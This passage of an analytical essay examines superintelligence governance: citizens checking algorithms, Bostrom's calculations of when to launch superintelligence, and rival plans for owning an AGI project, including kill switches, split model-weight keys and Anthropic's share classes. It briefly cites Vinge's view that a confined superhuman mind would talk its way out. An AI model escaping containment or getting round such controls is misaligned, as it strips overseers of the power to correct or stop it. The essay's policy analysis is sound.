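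Veitas and Weinbaum expect motives to change once survival is secure. They give the example of clothes, which served mainly to protect the body until people had enough of them and began to choose them for style. This is good evidence that values change with wealth, but people also compete over fashion. Newtown might build ever larger computers to express its style. If Oldtown considered the hot springs beneath the plant sacred, no amount of electricity would resolve the dispute.

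The scheme also has a timing problem, because it relies on the abundance it is supposed to help produce. Veitas and Weinbaum describe this as positive feedback, which is possible, but the process would have to begin before there is abundance. Their argument for variety applies even in a poor world, since many different communities are less likely to fail together. But easy exit and voluntary funding are much harder to maintain in a poor world, and Oldtown would have to get through that period without a rule that protects the weak.

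### Whether citizens can check the algorithms

Oldtown's victory in the vote matters only to the extent that the town can check whether the software implements the result. Suppose the software correctly reports an average supply of 60 megawatts but delivers 85 in summer and 35 in winter. Residents could discover this with ordinary meters, without understanding the software, and publish the readings.

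Now suppose Newtown announces that Oldtown's supply must stop for three years or the underground heat will run out. Residents can't check this with meters, so they have to judge a geological model that perhaps only Newtown understands. They could ask another AI system for a second opinion, which is sensible if its makers have no stake in the plant, but then they would have to trust that system instead. Hughes accepts that people will probably always have to delegate such work to experts.

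He also proposes enhancing people. He expects that only "cyborg citizens" will be able to follow what the powerful do once algorithms carry out much of it, and he compares enhancement to literacy, which enabled more people to take part in politics. Literacy is a fair precedent, but most people could learn to read about as well as the powerful did. If Newtown improves itself faster than Oldtown, the gap will remain however many implants Oldtown buys. The choice to get an implant is also less free than it sounds, because residents who refuse would keep their votes but lose much of their influence.

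IEET's *Danaher Publishes The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) announced a paper in which Danaher asks whether government by algorithm threatens political legitimacy. Rost's point about comparable minds gives one reason to think it does, because people cannot endorse reasons they cannot follow. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) gives another, which would apply even if everyone understood the algorithm. It rejects the view that solving a social problem means finding the best way to satisfy fixed preferences. Software that simply took "60" and "100" as inputs would leave out the debate in which either community might change its mind.

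Hughes agrees that debate is needed. He replies that critics of algorithmic government blame computers for the faults of the political and economic systems that use them, and that the remedy is accountability. Some evidence supports him. Courts have used algorithms to recommend bail and parole, and researchers without any implants found that the data behind them reflected racial bias. The researchers needed records they could inspect and the freedom to publish their findings. Oldtown could demand both before letting software run the plant.

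## Bostrom's calculation of when to build superintelligence

Hughes, Veitas and Weinbaum describe how people might live alongside post-humans, but not when anyone should take the risk of creating them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate which launch date would give people now alive the longest and best lives. He often finds that the best date is soon, even if the launch might kill everyone.

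Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation could kill the patient today, but without it he will probably die within months. Bostrom thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which some opponents of superintelligence use. A person can stay safe by declining to play Russian roulette, but about 170,000 people already die every day without superintelligence. In response to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the subject, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says one could equally claim that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

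Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Generations who might live later matter only to the extent that existing people care about them, and he mostly leaves that concern out. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

### The simplest model

Let p be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Let L0 be the average number of years people have left without it, and L1 the number they would have if the launch went well. Launching raises life expectancy if

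(1 − p) × L1 > L0,

which is the same as

p < 1 − L0/L1.

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, because world life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. For L1, he supposes superintelligence would cure ageing. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a 0.05% to 0.08% chance of dying each year. If everyone's chance stayed at 0.07% for ever, people would live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. The highest risk worth taking is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%.

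If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%. If people gained only 20 years, so that L1 was 60, it would fall to 33.3%.

A reader pointed out that the same arithmetic would favour killing 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% very long lives. In the discussion below the online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered that the model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that it ignores how the years are distributed. His reply is fair, although the paper's heading for these figures is "Acceptable AI-risk".

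### What people gain and lose by waiting

Waiting is usually an option. A patient might put off an operation until surgeons have a safer method, and people might likewise delay superintelligence while researchers make it safer. But some people would die during the delay.

Bostrom assumes that 1 in 40 people dies each year before the launch, whatever their age, and that safety research reduces the remaining risk by a constant percentage each year. Life expectancy with a launch after t years is then

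E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁.

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r measures how fast research reduces that risk. The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow. The best delay is the one at which E(t) stops rising:

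t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If this comes out at zero or less, the model favours launching immediately.

Suppose that a launch today has a 50% chance of killing everyone and that research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom's formula gives these results:

| Delay | People still alive at launch | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving both | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
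| None | 100% | 50% | 50% | 700 years |
| 5 years | 88% | 30% | 62% | 875 years |
| 9.4 years | 79% | 19% | 64% | 910 years |
| 20 years | 61% | 6% | 57% | 813 years |
| 30 years | 47% | 2% | 46% | 668 years |

The best delay is 9.4 years, which matches Bostrom's table. At first, each year of research saves more people than ordinary causes kill in that year. Later, the remaining risk is so small that reducing it by another tenth saves fewer people than die from ordinary causes.

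Both very fast and very slow research favour an early launch. If safety work removed 90% of the risk each year, the best delay would be only 1.7 years, because most of the danger would soon be gone. If it removed 1% a year, the model would launch at once, since waiting would achieve so little. With no safety progress at all, it launches immediately even at a risk of 95%, because that is still below the limit of 97.1%. (One figure in the table is wrong. A reader noticed that for a 95% risk and 1% progress the delay should be 31.4 years, not 14.3, and the formula confirms this.)

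### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

Bostrom then adds three refinements, one on top of another. The first is a discount rate of 3% a year, for people who care less about their lives the further off they are. The second makes life after a successful launch twice as good as life now. The third makes each extra year worth less than the one before, since most people would rather add ten years to a life of 30 than to a life of 1,390. The best delays change as follows:

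| Model | 20% risk, 10% progress a year | 50% risk, 10% progress a year | 50% risk, 1% progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | 8 months | 9.4 years | none |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life also twice as good | none | 6.7 years | none |
| Extra years also worth less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Bostrom concludes that the refinements don't overturn the basic result. That is true of the middle column, where the best delay stays between about seven and eleven years. In the right-hand column it varies from zero to 29 years, even though the initial risk and the pace of safety research stay the same. Nobody knows which column is more accurate, because nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk of extinction.

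Discounting also lowers the 97% figure by more than these delays would lead one to expect. At 3% a year, the 40 years people expect now are worth about 18 years of life today, and the 1,400 years expected after a successful launch are worth about 33. A successful launch is then worth less than twice as much as ordinary life, compared with 35 times as much without discounting. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to about 44%. Making life after launch twice as good raises it to 72%.

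The last refinement is milder than it may sound. Bostrom uses a formula in which the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74, based on studies of how people value years of life. Under this formula, leaving discounting aside, someone with 40 years left would accept a coin toss between dying immediately and living another 102 years. Bostrom says that few people would risk death on a coin toss to double their remaining life, and it is hard to believe that many would do so to multiply it by about two and a half.

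Even with all three refinements, the optimal launch date in the model comes while the risk is still high. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the optimal launch is after 8.4 years, when there is a 20.6% chance that everyone will die.

### Who would want to go sooner

The average doesn't show how much the best delay differs between people. With a 50% risk and progress of 10% a year, the basic formula gives a best delay of nearly 13 years for someone with 60 years left to live, but only about four months for someone with ten. The older person would probably die before the younger one's preferred date. People who are ill, poor or miserable may also prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose.

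Bostrom considers what follows if we give priority to the worse off, meaning that a benefit counts for more if it goes to someone whose life is going badly. He has no table for this, but argues that it would make the best date earlier, because the old and the sick can't wait long and the poor have more to gain. He thinks people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

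One could object that the young should have priority because the old have already had their share. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little. This view would delay the launch considerably, since the young would be risking something that the old already have. Bostrom rejects it. He thinks extra years in old age seem unattractive mainly because of illness, loneliness and pain, which rejuvenation would remove or reduce. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks 70 years are enough for a person in perfect health, but it is less convincing as an answer to the young, who may care more about reaching 70 than about reaching 1,000.

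### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the models so far, superintelligence is available today and safety research proceeds at a steady rate. Bostrom's later models separate the time before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go much faster at the start of that pause, because researchers could experiment on the actual system and use it to help them.

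In one scenario AGI is already available, and safety research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. If the initial risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. By then the risk is about 26%, and another year of research would reduce it by just over one percentage point.

In another scenario, AGI would normally take ten years, and research before then would reduce the risk by only 5% a year. If people could bring AGI forward as much as they liked, the best plan at an initial risk of 50% would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's motto for such plans is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that a ship should reach the harbour quickly and then dock carefully.

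The motto depends on the burst of research after AGI arrives. Some improvement is reasonable to expect, since engineers usually learn more from studying a machine than from speculating about it. But Bostrom chose the rates for illustration, and researchers can benefit from the burst only if they can study the system without losing control of it. Vinge would not have counted on their keeping control, because he thought a confined superhuman mind would eventually talk its way out.

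A fixed pause may also be too long for a safe system or too short for a dangerous one, so Bostrom adds a model in which researchers run tests and launch only when the results are good enough. The tests are crude. A system with a 20% risk, for instance, passes four times out of five. In the scenario where AGI is already available, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. Bostrom says tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

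It is also unclear who could carry out the pause. Bostrom is fairly favourable to a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months, less than the 1.3 years in the example. A longer pause would require rivals to agree or governments to step in. He warns that a government might exempt its military, that development might move to less careful countries, and that a worldwide ban might become permanent or need an oppressive system to enforce it.

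Bostrom says that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". The models assume that somebody can choose the date, and he acknowledges that no one has that much control. They are therefore not enough to determine whether a government should impose a moratorium, since that would also depend on how well the moratorium worked and what other effects it had.

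### How much depends on living for 1,400 years

The figure of 1,400 years is an estimate of how long people would live if they stopped ageing, and is not evidence that superintelligence could stop ageing. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* reports that Bostrom called 1,200 to 1,400 years "a quite conservative lower bound" in a November 2026 interview, and notes that neither the interview nor the paper offers any clinical evidence.

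Bostrom's argument can hold even if such long lives are unlikely. Suppose a successful launch had a one in ten chance of giving people 1,400 more years, and otherwise left them with 40. The average would be 176 years, and under the simplest model any risk below 77% would still be justified. But this is also a reason to distrust that model, since a large enough benefit can justify almost any gamble even if it is unlikely. With 3% discounting, the same one in ten chance would justify a risk of only about 7%, unless life also became better in other ways.

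The surgery comparison also assumes that no other treatment is likely. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates the chance that ordinary medicine, perhaps with the help of weaker AI, will slow ageing first. Bostrom does calculate how slower ageing would affect the timing. If the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI became available, the best pause in the example above would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. He agreed in the discussion that advancing longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer delay worthwhile. His models therefore support spending more on such research now, whatever one thinks about the launch.

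In Bostrom's models, a launch either kills people or gives them longer lives. Another reader feared that a superintelligence might obey a few powerful people and let them dominate everyone else forever. If some outcomes are worse than death, the highest acceptable risk of failure is lower than Bostrom's formula implies. If only the rich received the treatment, average lifespan could rise enormously while most people gained nothing. This would also undermine the argument based on giving priority to the worse off.

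### Leaving out future generations

According to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, the journalist Steven Levy pointed out to Bostrom in an interview for Wired that a patient who dies in surgery is survived by his children, whereas nobody will ever be born again if superintelligence kills everyone. Bostrom answered that he had been very concerned about this, but that this paper was about a different question, what would be best for people who already exist.

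In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the restriction very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped persuade people that the far future matters enormously. In the online discussion, Oliver Habryka compared the person-affecting view to that of someone who would kill anybody to survive. He argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

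Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view all things considered. He thinks it might deserve some seats in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories share the decision, and he considers it useful to work out what each theory implies. He added that voters and governments spend far more on people alive today than on people who might live in the future. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

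Habryka is right about that, and even a little concern for future people changes the result. One reader reran the basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the launch moved from 8 months away to 11 years away. People could still expect to live another 1,008 years, down from 1,120. By Bostrom's formula, the delay would cut the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to 6%, and someone who cared at all about humanity's survival would think that well worth the lost years.

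### Children, and a world people understand

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that even people who give no thought to distant generations want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. In his view, they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

On children, Bostrom argues that affection runs in both directions. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait, but they might accept an earlier one for her sake. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out, which is plausible for relatives who are already alive. But extinction would also frustrate a woman's hope of having grandchildren one day, and concern for her parents does not cancel that hope.

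Bostrom said that people's desire for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he has left for possible future work. This is a large omission from a calculation about what is good for existing people, since many of them would consider the end of humanity a disaster apart from their own deaths.

He was more confident about understanding, since AI could explain the world better and perhaps improve people's minds, and most technology is already a mystery to its users. He may be right if people simply want explanations. But an elderly farmer who says he no longer understands the world may mean that his skills are useless and his neighbours have gone, which better explanations wouldn't change.

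### One operation on everybody

Nobody could opt out of a launch of superintelligence, because it would save or kill everyone, whether or not they wanted it. A heart patient can decline an operation even if every surgeon thinks that's a mistake. The launch is more like a single operation on a whole ward, in which either every patient recovers or every patient dies. If one patient refused, the surgeon couldn't justify going ahead by showing that the operation would raise that patient's life expectancy.

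Häggström complains that the paper doesn't mention consent, and calls this "shockingly elitist". He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, but doesn't require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a complete ban. He expects most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He gives no survey evidence for this, but it is at least as plausible as assuming they would accept 20%.

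Bostrom's calculations don't support the claim that people would agree to the launch if they understood how much life they stood to gain. Fully informed people would still disagree about it, because they differ in how long they have left, how much they discount the future and how much they care about those who come later. Häggström also rejects this argument from hypothetical consent as paternalism.

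Kulveit similarly argued in the discussion that the surgery comparison leaves the decision to a social planner and ignores the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that one can work out the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds and leave the decision to the patient. He also expects processes that are not "maximally legitimate" to decide the matter anyway, so he thinks the main question may be how various people might want to influence those processes.

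This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but the doctor in his example knows whose consent she needs. The paper is also less neutral than Bostrom's reply suggests. He writes without qualification that developing superintelligence "is not like playing Russian roulette". In the copy on his website, he writes that it is "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the forum copy he writes only that this is "plausible". Häggström dreads what policymakers might do with the paper, and a minister reading it quickly could easily remember the surgery and forget the qualifications.

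Delay also needs a justification, because a woman with terminal cancer who would gladly accept a 50% risk cannot opt out of a moratorium, just as a healthy student cannot opt out of a launch. A fair vote therefore seems more suitable than individual consent, as with the neighbours and their roof. But the neighbours were voting on a shared bill, and it is much less obvious that a majority may expose a minority to a 20% chance of death, however many extra years they all stand to gain.

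## Who would own the project: open shareholding or an international body

Bostrom's timing models assume that somebody can choose when to launch a superintelligence, but don't specify who. Two detailed plans for owning the project partly answer that question. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes that companies should build AGI and that people and governments worldwide should be able to buy shares in them. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, instead proposes that a group of governments build it together through a body modelled on Intelsat, the treaty organisation that ran communications satellites. Bostrom says he has no strong conviction about his plan and wants people to be able to compare it with others. Forethought is sure that many details of its own plan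 are wrong.

### A company that anyone can invest in

Bostrom's plan has five elements:

1. Companies developing AGI sell shares widely, including to foreigners.
2. Companies and governments make it hard for any government to seize the project.
3. The companies adopt stronger internal controls than an ordinary large firm has.
4. They work under government rules for responsible AI, or in partnership with the government.
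5. Countries add international agreements as far as these are useful and achievable.

Bostrom illustrates open shareholding with an imaginary American firm, AGI Corp. Foreign governments, including strategic rivals of the United States, may buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Anyone in the world can buy class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry 10 votes and class C shares 1,000, and AGI Corp might sell these only to citizens of countries that have accepted a framework for responsible AI, or give class C shares to its founders. The American government can still ban an unsafe product or halt development. Bostrom doesn't say whether there should be one such company or several. If there is only one, the government might help it by letting it buy its competitors and by restricting their access to chips.

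Such a firm would be in serious danger of expropriation, in which a government takes a company or its profits from the owners, because it might make huge profits while employing few people. Bostrom suggests several defences. Politicians could promise not to nationalise the firm or tax away its profits, ideally in laws and treaties. The firm could keep some of its data centres and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) abroad. Foreign countries could also hold cryptographic keys, and the American data centres would run only while enough keyholders kept sending signals. If there were nine keyholders and the data centres needed six signals, any four countries, but no fewer, could stop them.

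Bostrom also relies on self-interest, since politicians and business leaders who own shares would lose money if the government seized the firm. But those politicians would also lose money if they passed expensive safety rules, so the second element of the plan may weaken the fourth.

### Why not a Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat?

Some people want the United States government to build AGI itself, as it built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. Bostrom objects that this would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares a national project with open shareholding using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. He puts world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A national project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal say in it, because nobody else would have any. He also doubts that Americans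 would have much say, since even Vice President Harry Truman learned of the Manhattan Project only after Franklin Roosevelt died.

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, is a model for joint research by many governments. Espionage hardly matters in particle physics, but keeping models secret would be hard in an AGI project with staff from all over the world. Governments would also have to pay for the project and might take years to negotiate it. Bostrom considers Intelsat closer to his own plan, because its members invested money and expected a return. He prefers his plan because private investors can take part and company law already exists. He concedes that a collaboration between governments might seem more legitimate than a company, and that its foreign members might pay less American tax.

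### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are home to essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out makes China more likely to join later. Forethought admits the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks a broader one may not be feasible.

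The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The project would reserve 10% for all countries in good standing, half divided equally among them and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries would get votes. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI and when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

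The project would have a monopoly. Members would agree not to train any AI system with more than 10²⁷ calculations without the project's approval. Non-member countries that kept to the same limit would be in good standing, and would get cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would refuse all AI-related trade with countries that did not keep to the limit. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be.

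Forethought's greatest concern, apart from racing, is that one country might use a superintelligence to become a world dictatorship. Its plan would therefore put half of the data centres outside the United States and give the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches that can shut them down. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The AI should not be loyal to any one country or person.

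The voting rules protect the other members less than they appear to. If companies and individuals bought all of the remaining 23%, countries would hold only 77% of the equity, and the American 52% would be 67.5% of the voting equity, just over two-thirds. The United States would then be restrained only by the rule that six founders must agree, and Forethought's draft treaty omits that rule and mentions only a two-thirds majority of votes. Forethought may intend the American share of the votes to stay at 52% whatever private investors buy, but the treaty would need a clause to that effect.

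### What the real Intelsat did

Intelsat was a good precedent for shared ownership but not for a monopoly. Bostrom describes Intelsat as based in Washington, with member countries voting roughly in proportion to their investment and their use of the satellites. It paid members a return and contracted out work to companies. The United States dominated it at first, but other countries gradually gained power. Intelsat also had a chamber in which every country had one vote. Forethought's plan has no equivalent for countries outside the founding group.

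The Soviet Union and other socialist countries set up a rival system, Intersputnik, and several countries launched satellites of their own. These rival systems did not endanger Intelsat's customers, but a second AGI project might endanger everyone, so Forethought's plan needs a monopoly that Intelsat never had. The other members might also have too little time to gain power gradually if an intelligence explosion took only a few years. Intelsat eventually became a private company, and its shares traded publicly from 2013 to 2020, so it ended up closer to Bostrom's plan than to Forethought's.

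### A standard for people who disagree

People need a standard to judge the plans, but they disagree about politics. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) try to avoid this problem by asking how the prospect of superintelligence should change each political view. They call this a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point, like a weather map that shows the wind direction in each place. Here the points are political views, and the arrows show which way each view should move.

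A guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone on Earth would have cost about $300 trillion in 2018, more than twice what the world produced, so even a socialist could not have supported it. If superintelligence made the world economy 50 to 75 times larger, the same income would cost 5% of output. A socialist would then have a strong reason to support it, and a conservative who thinks the rich owe the poor only a little might well support it too. Someone who thinks all redistribution is theft would still oppose it, because their objection does not depend on the cost.

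Bostrom and colleagues use this approach to derive aims in four groups:

- **Efficiency:** rapid progress, safety, the ability to prevent a global catastrophe, and an orderly transition.
- **Allocation:** some benefit for everyone who bears the risk, at least a little generosity towards causes that have become cheap, and no needless upheaval in who owns what.
- **Population:** no mistreatment of digital minds that can suffer, and some control over how fast such minds multiply.
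- **Process:** wise and technically competent decisions, made quickly, under rules that people can change as circumstances change.

### Efficiency and the price of a monopoly

Bostrom's plan would be much quicker to start, because the companies, the stock exchanges and property law already exist. Forethought's would probably be safer if governments managed to set it up. A project far ahead of all others could slow down at a dangerous moment, and Forethought thinks that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. If there were several companies, each would fear that the others would carry on while it paused. Bostrom's plan would have the same advantage only in its single-company version, and the government would then have to suppress that company's competitors.

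A monopoly also deprives people of alternatives. Forethought lists the concentration and abuse of power among the drawbacks of its plan compared with well-regulated private companies. It replies that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member fears the others and will insist on checks. This is reasonable if the other members have enough power to enforce those checks, but they would have very little over everyday decisions, since the United States could outvote them all.

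Bostrom replies that a project under his plan needs the approval of both the company and the host government, whereas a Manhattan Project needs only the government's. A second veto is useful when the two disagree. But if AGI Corp and the government both wanted to use AI to stay in power, neither would veto it, and with only one company there would be no competitor to turn to.

### Ten rich people and ninety others

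Some readers objected that shareholders are not the public. Suppose, for example, that the world has 100 people, ten of whom own 75% of the wealth while the other ninety own 25%, with wealth divided equally within each group. If everyone invests the same fraction of their wealth in AGI Corp and each share carries one vote, each rich person has 7.5% of the votes and each of the others has about 0.28%.

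In a hypothetical company, AGI Corp, ten rich shareholders each own 7.5% of the shares, and ninety others split the remaining 25% equally. The company can pay out its profit of 100 as dividends or spend it on free medicine worth 1 to each person. The ten prefer the dividend, which would give them 7.5 each, while the ninety prefer the medicine because the dividend would give them only about 0.28 each. The dividend wins by 75 to 25 if people vote by shares, but the medicine wins by 90 to 10 if each person has one vote.

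| Who votes | People with any vote | Fewest people who can win |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders, with one vote per share | 100 | 7 |
| Everyone, with one vote each | 100 | 51 |
| Citizens of a host country that has 4 of the 100 people | 4 | 3 |
| Shareholders, if a founder with 0.1% of the shares has 1,000 votes on each | 100 | 1 |

Bostrom answers the complaint about inequality by asking "compared to what?" If the alternative is a national project, he would point to the third row, where 96 people have no vote. He adds that charities, religious organisations and governments could buy shares on behalf of the poor, and that governments could tax the profits and spend the money on everyone. These are good reasons to prefer open shareholding to a closed national project, but they don't show that shareholders have a right to decide for other people. A factory's owners have the right to choose what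 it makes, but not to expose the neighbours to a risk of death without asking them.

The last row depends on Bostrom's class C shares. He chose the figure of 1,000 votes only as an illustration, and says that ideally both profits and votes should be widely spread. But his plan permits such shares, and if each carried enough votes, one person could control AGI Corp even if it had millions of shareholders.

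Forethought's project has a better claim to represent people, because citizens of democracies can vote out the governments that sit on its board. But the nine founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's population. Other governments would need to provide more than 1% of the investment to get a seat, which many could not afford.

Forethought's plan comes closest to the standard for sharing benefits set by Bostrom and colleagues, closer than Bostrom's own plan, open global investment. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but shares the risk from superintelligence, and so should share the benefits. Under open global investment, she gets nothing unless somebody invests for her or a government passes on some of the profits. Forethought's plan reserves a share for her country. If the project were worth $1.5 trillion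 and every country qualified, Azerbaijan's share would be worth about $480 million, or $47 for each of its roughly ten million people. That is very little in return for a risk of death, and her government might keep it. But the share would grow with the value of the project, and she would not have to buy shares herself.

### Digital minds and quick decisions

Neither plan does much for digital minds. Bostrom notes that a listed company would find it awkward to tell investors it had given up billions because its AI models had a 40% chance of being conscious. A private company with sympathetic owners could give up the money more easily, so selling shares to the public might make digital minds worse off. Forethought's draft treaty doesn't mention digital minds, although a monopoly could protect them without losing business to a competitor that didn't.

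Voting by shares does have an advantage if digital minds can copy themselves. Bostrom and colleagues worry that such minds might win elections this way, as Newtown's inhabitants could in the dispute over the power plant, but the copies would own no more shares between them than the original did. But Forethought distributes 5% of the equity by population, so it would have to decide whether copies count.

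Bostrom expects decisions during an intelligence explosion to resemble those of a military campaign, which depends on commanders in the field because nobody can write regulations fast enough. Company executives can act faster than a board of governments. But he admits that more would then depend on the values and competence of whoever held the key positions, and shareholders choose those people mainly to make money. Forethought seeks both speed and caution by letting the United States settle most matters but requiring wider agreement on the important ones. Its treaty would also be temporary, with a new arrangement due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first, so that people could correct its mistakes if they still had the power.

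### What would stop the host government

The United States could override either plan, but in an appendix added in August 2025, Bostrom argues that breaking a treaty would be easier for it than seizing shares. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed during the Second World War that their countries would keep sharing nuclear technology after the war, but in 1946, once the bomb had succeeded, the United States stopped sharing it with Britain. In American law, a later statute overrides an earlier treaty, and the foreign partner has no remedy in American courts. Foreign shareholders can go to court, because the Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes private property.

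Compensation would not give them back their influence, however. Bostrom himself describes how the US army seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, in breach of a treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million, but they have refused it because they want the land. A foreign government that had bought shares to gain a say over superintelligence would be in much the same position, because money could replace its dividends but not its votes.

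The government could forbid AGI Corp to sell its best systems abroad, or order it to serve the military first, without seizing the company or any foreigner's shares. Bostrom accepts this, because his plan relies on governments to regulate the company. He thinks a share in the profits would still give rivals such as China less reason to race, but probably would not persuade them to give up their own projects.

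The physical safeguards in both plans could therefore matter more than the legal ones. Kill switches are useful if a host government cannot disconnect them, but half of Forethought's data centres would be in the United States, where the government would have many chances to try. Splitting the weights between the founders is a stronger protection, but the project has to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the building might be able to copy it then.

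Another reader pointed out that investors have much weaker protection in China, where a leading company might also emerge. Bostrom replied that this makes his plan less likely there, but no less desirable. That is true, but the main argument for the plan is that it is feasible.

### How far Anthropic and OpenAI fit the plan in 2026

Bostrom wrote in 2025 that existing arrangements roughly resembled open global investment. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta were publicly traded, although a few people controlled them, while Anthropic and OpenAI were private. Anthropic moved closer to his plan by listing on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), it was the first frontier AI company to list publicly, and its initial public offering was the largest to date by amount raised. Anthropic and some existing investors sold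 980 million shares at $83 each, about 5% of a company valued at roughly $1.5 trillion.

CNBC's *Anthropic IPO live updates* (2026) quotes the founders' promise that everyone who owns the stock "becomes part of that effort" to steer AI safely. But owning the stock brings little control. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describe five classes of shares:

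| Class | Intended for | Share in profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | Yes | 49.9% on general matters |
| F | The seven founders | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | An independent trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Other employees | No | Limited matters only |
| N | Business partners | Yes | Almost none |

The founders own about 10% of Anthropic but hold 50.1% of the general vote regardless of how much they own. Alphabet and Amazon each own around a tenth of the company in non-voting stock.

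This makes control more unequal by Bostrom's own measure, the Gini coefficient. If class A shares are spread about as unequally as shares in general, with a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, general voting power has a coefficient of 0.95 to 0.96, because seven people hold half of it. That is about as unequal as the American national project that Bostrom criticised as more unequal than his plan. Anthropic therefore resembles open global investment in who can share the profits, but much less in who can make decisions.

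Anthropic comes closest on internal controls. Its trust should have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and they choose most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. It is less clear how independent the trust would be in a dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and expects the trust to run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. The share classes protect the founders against other shareholders but don't protect the company against a government. Bostrom's last two elements, public regulation and international agreements, have to come from governments.

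OpenAI is further from the plan. It was still unlisted when Anthropic's shares began trading, and The Paypers reports that a listing was likely in 2027 at the earliest. Until then, most people could invest in it only indirectly, for example by buying Microsoft shares, and OpenAI would be a small part of what they were buying.

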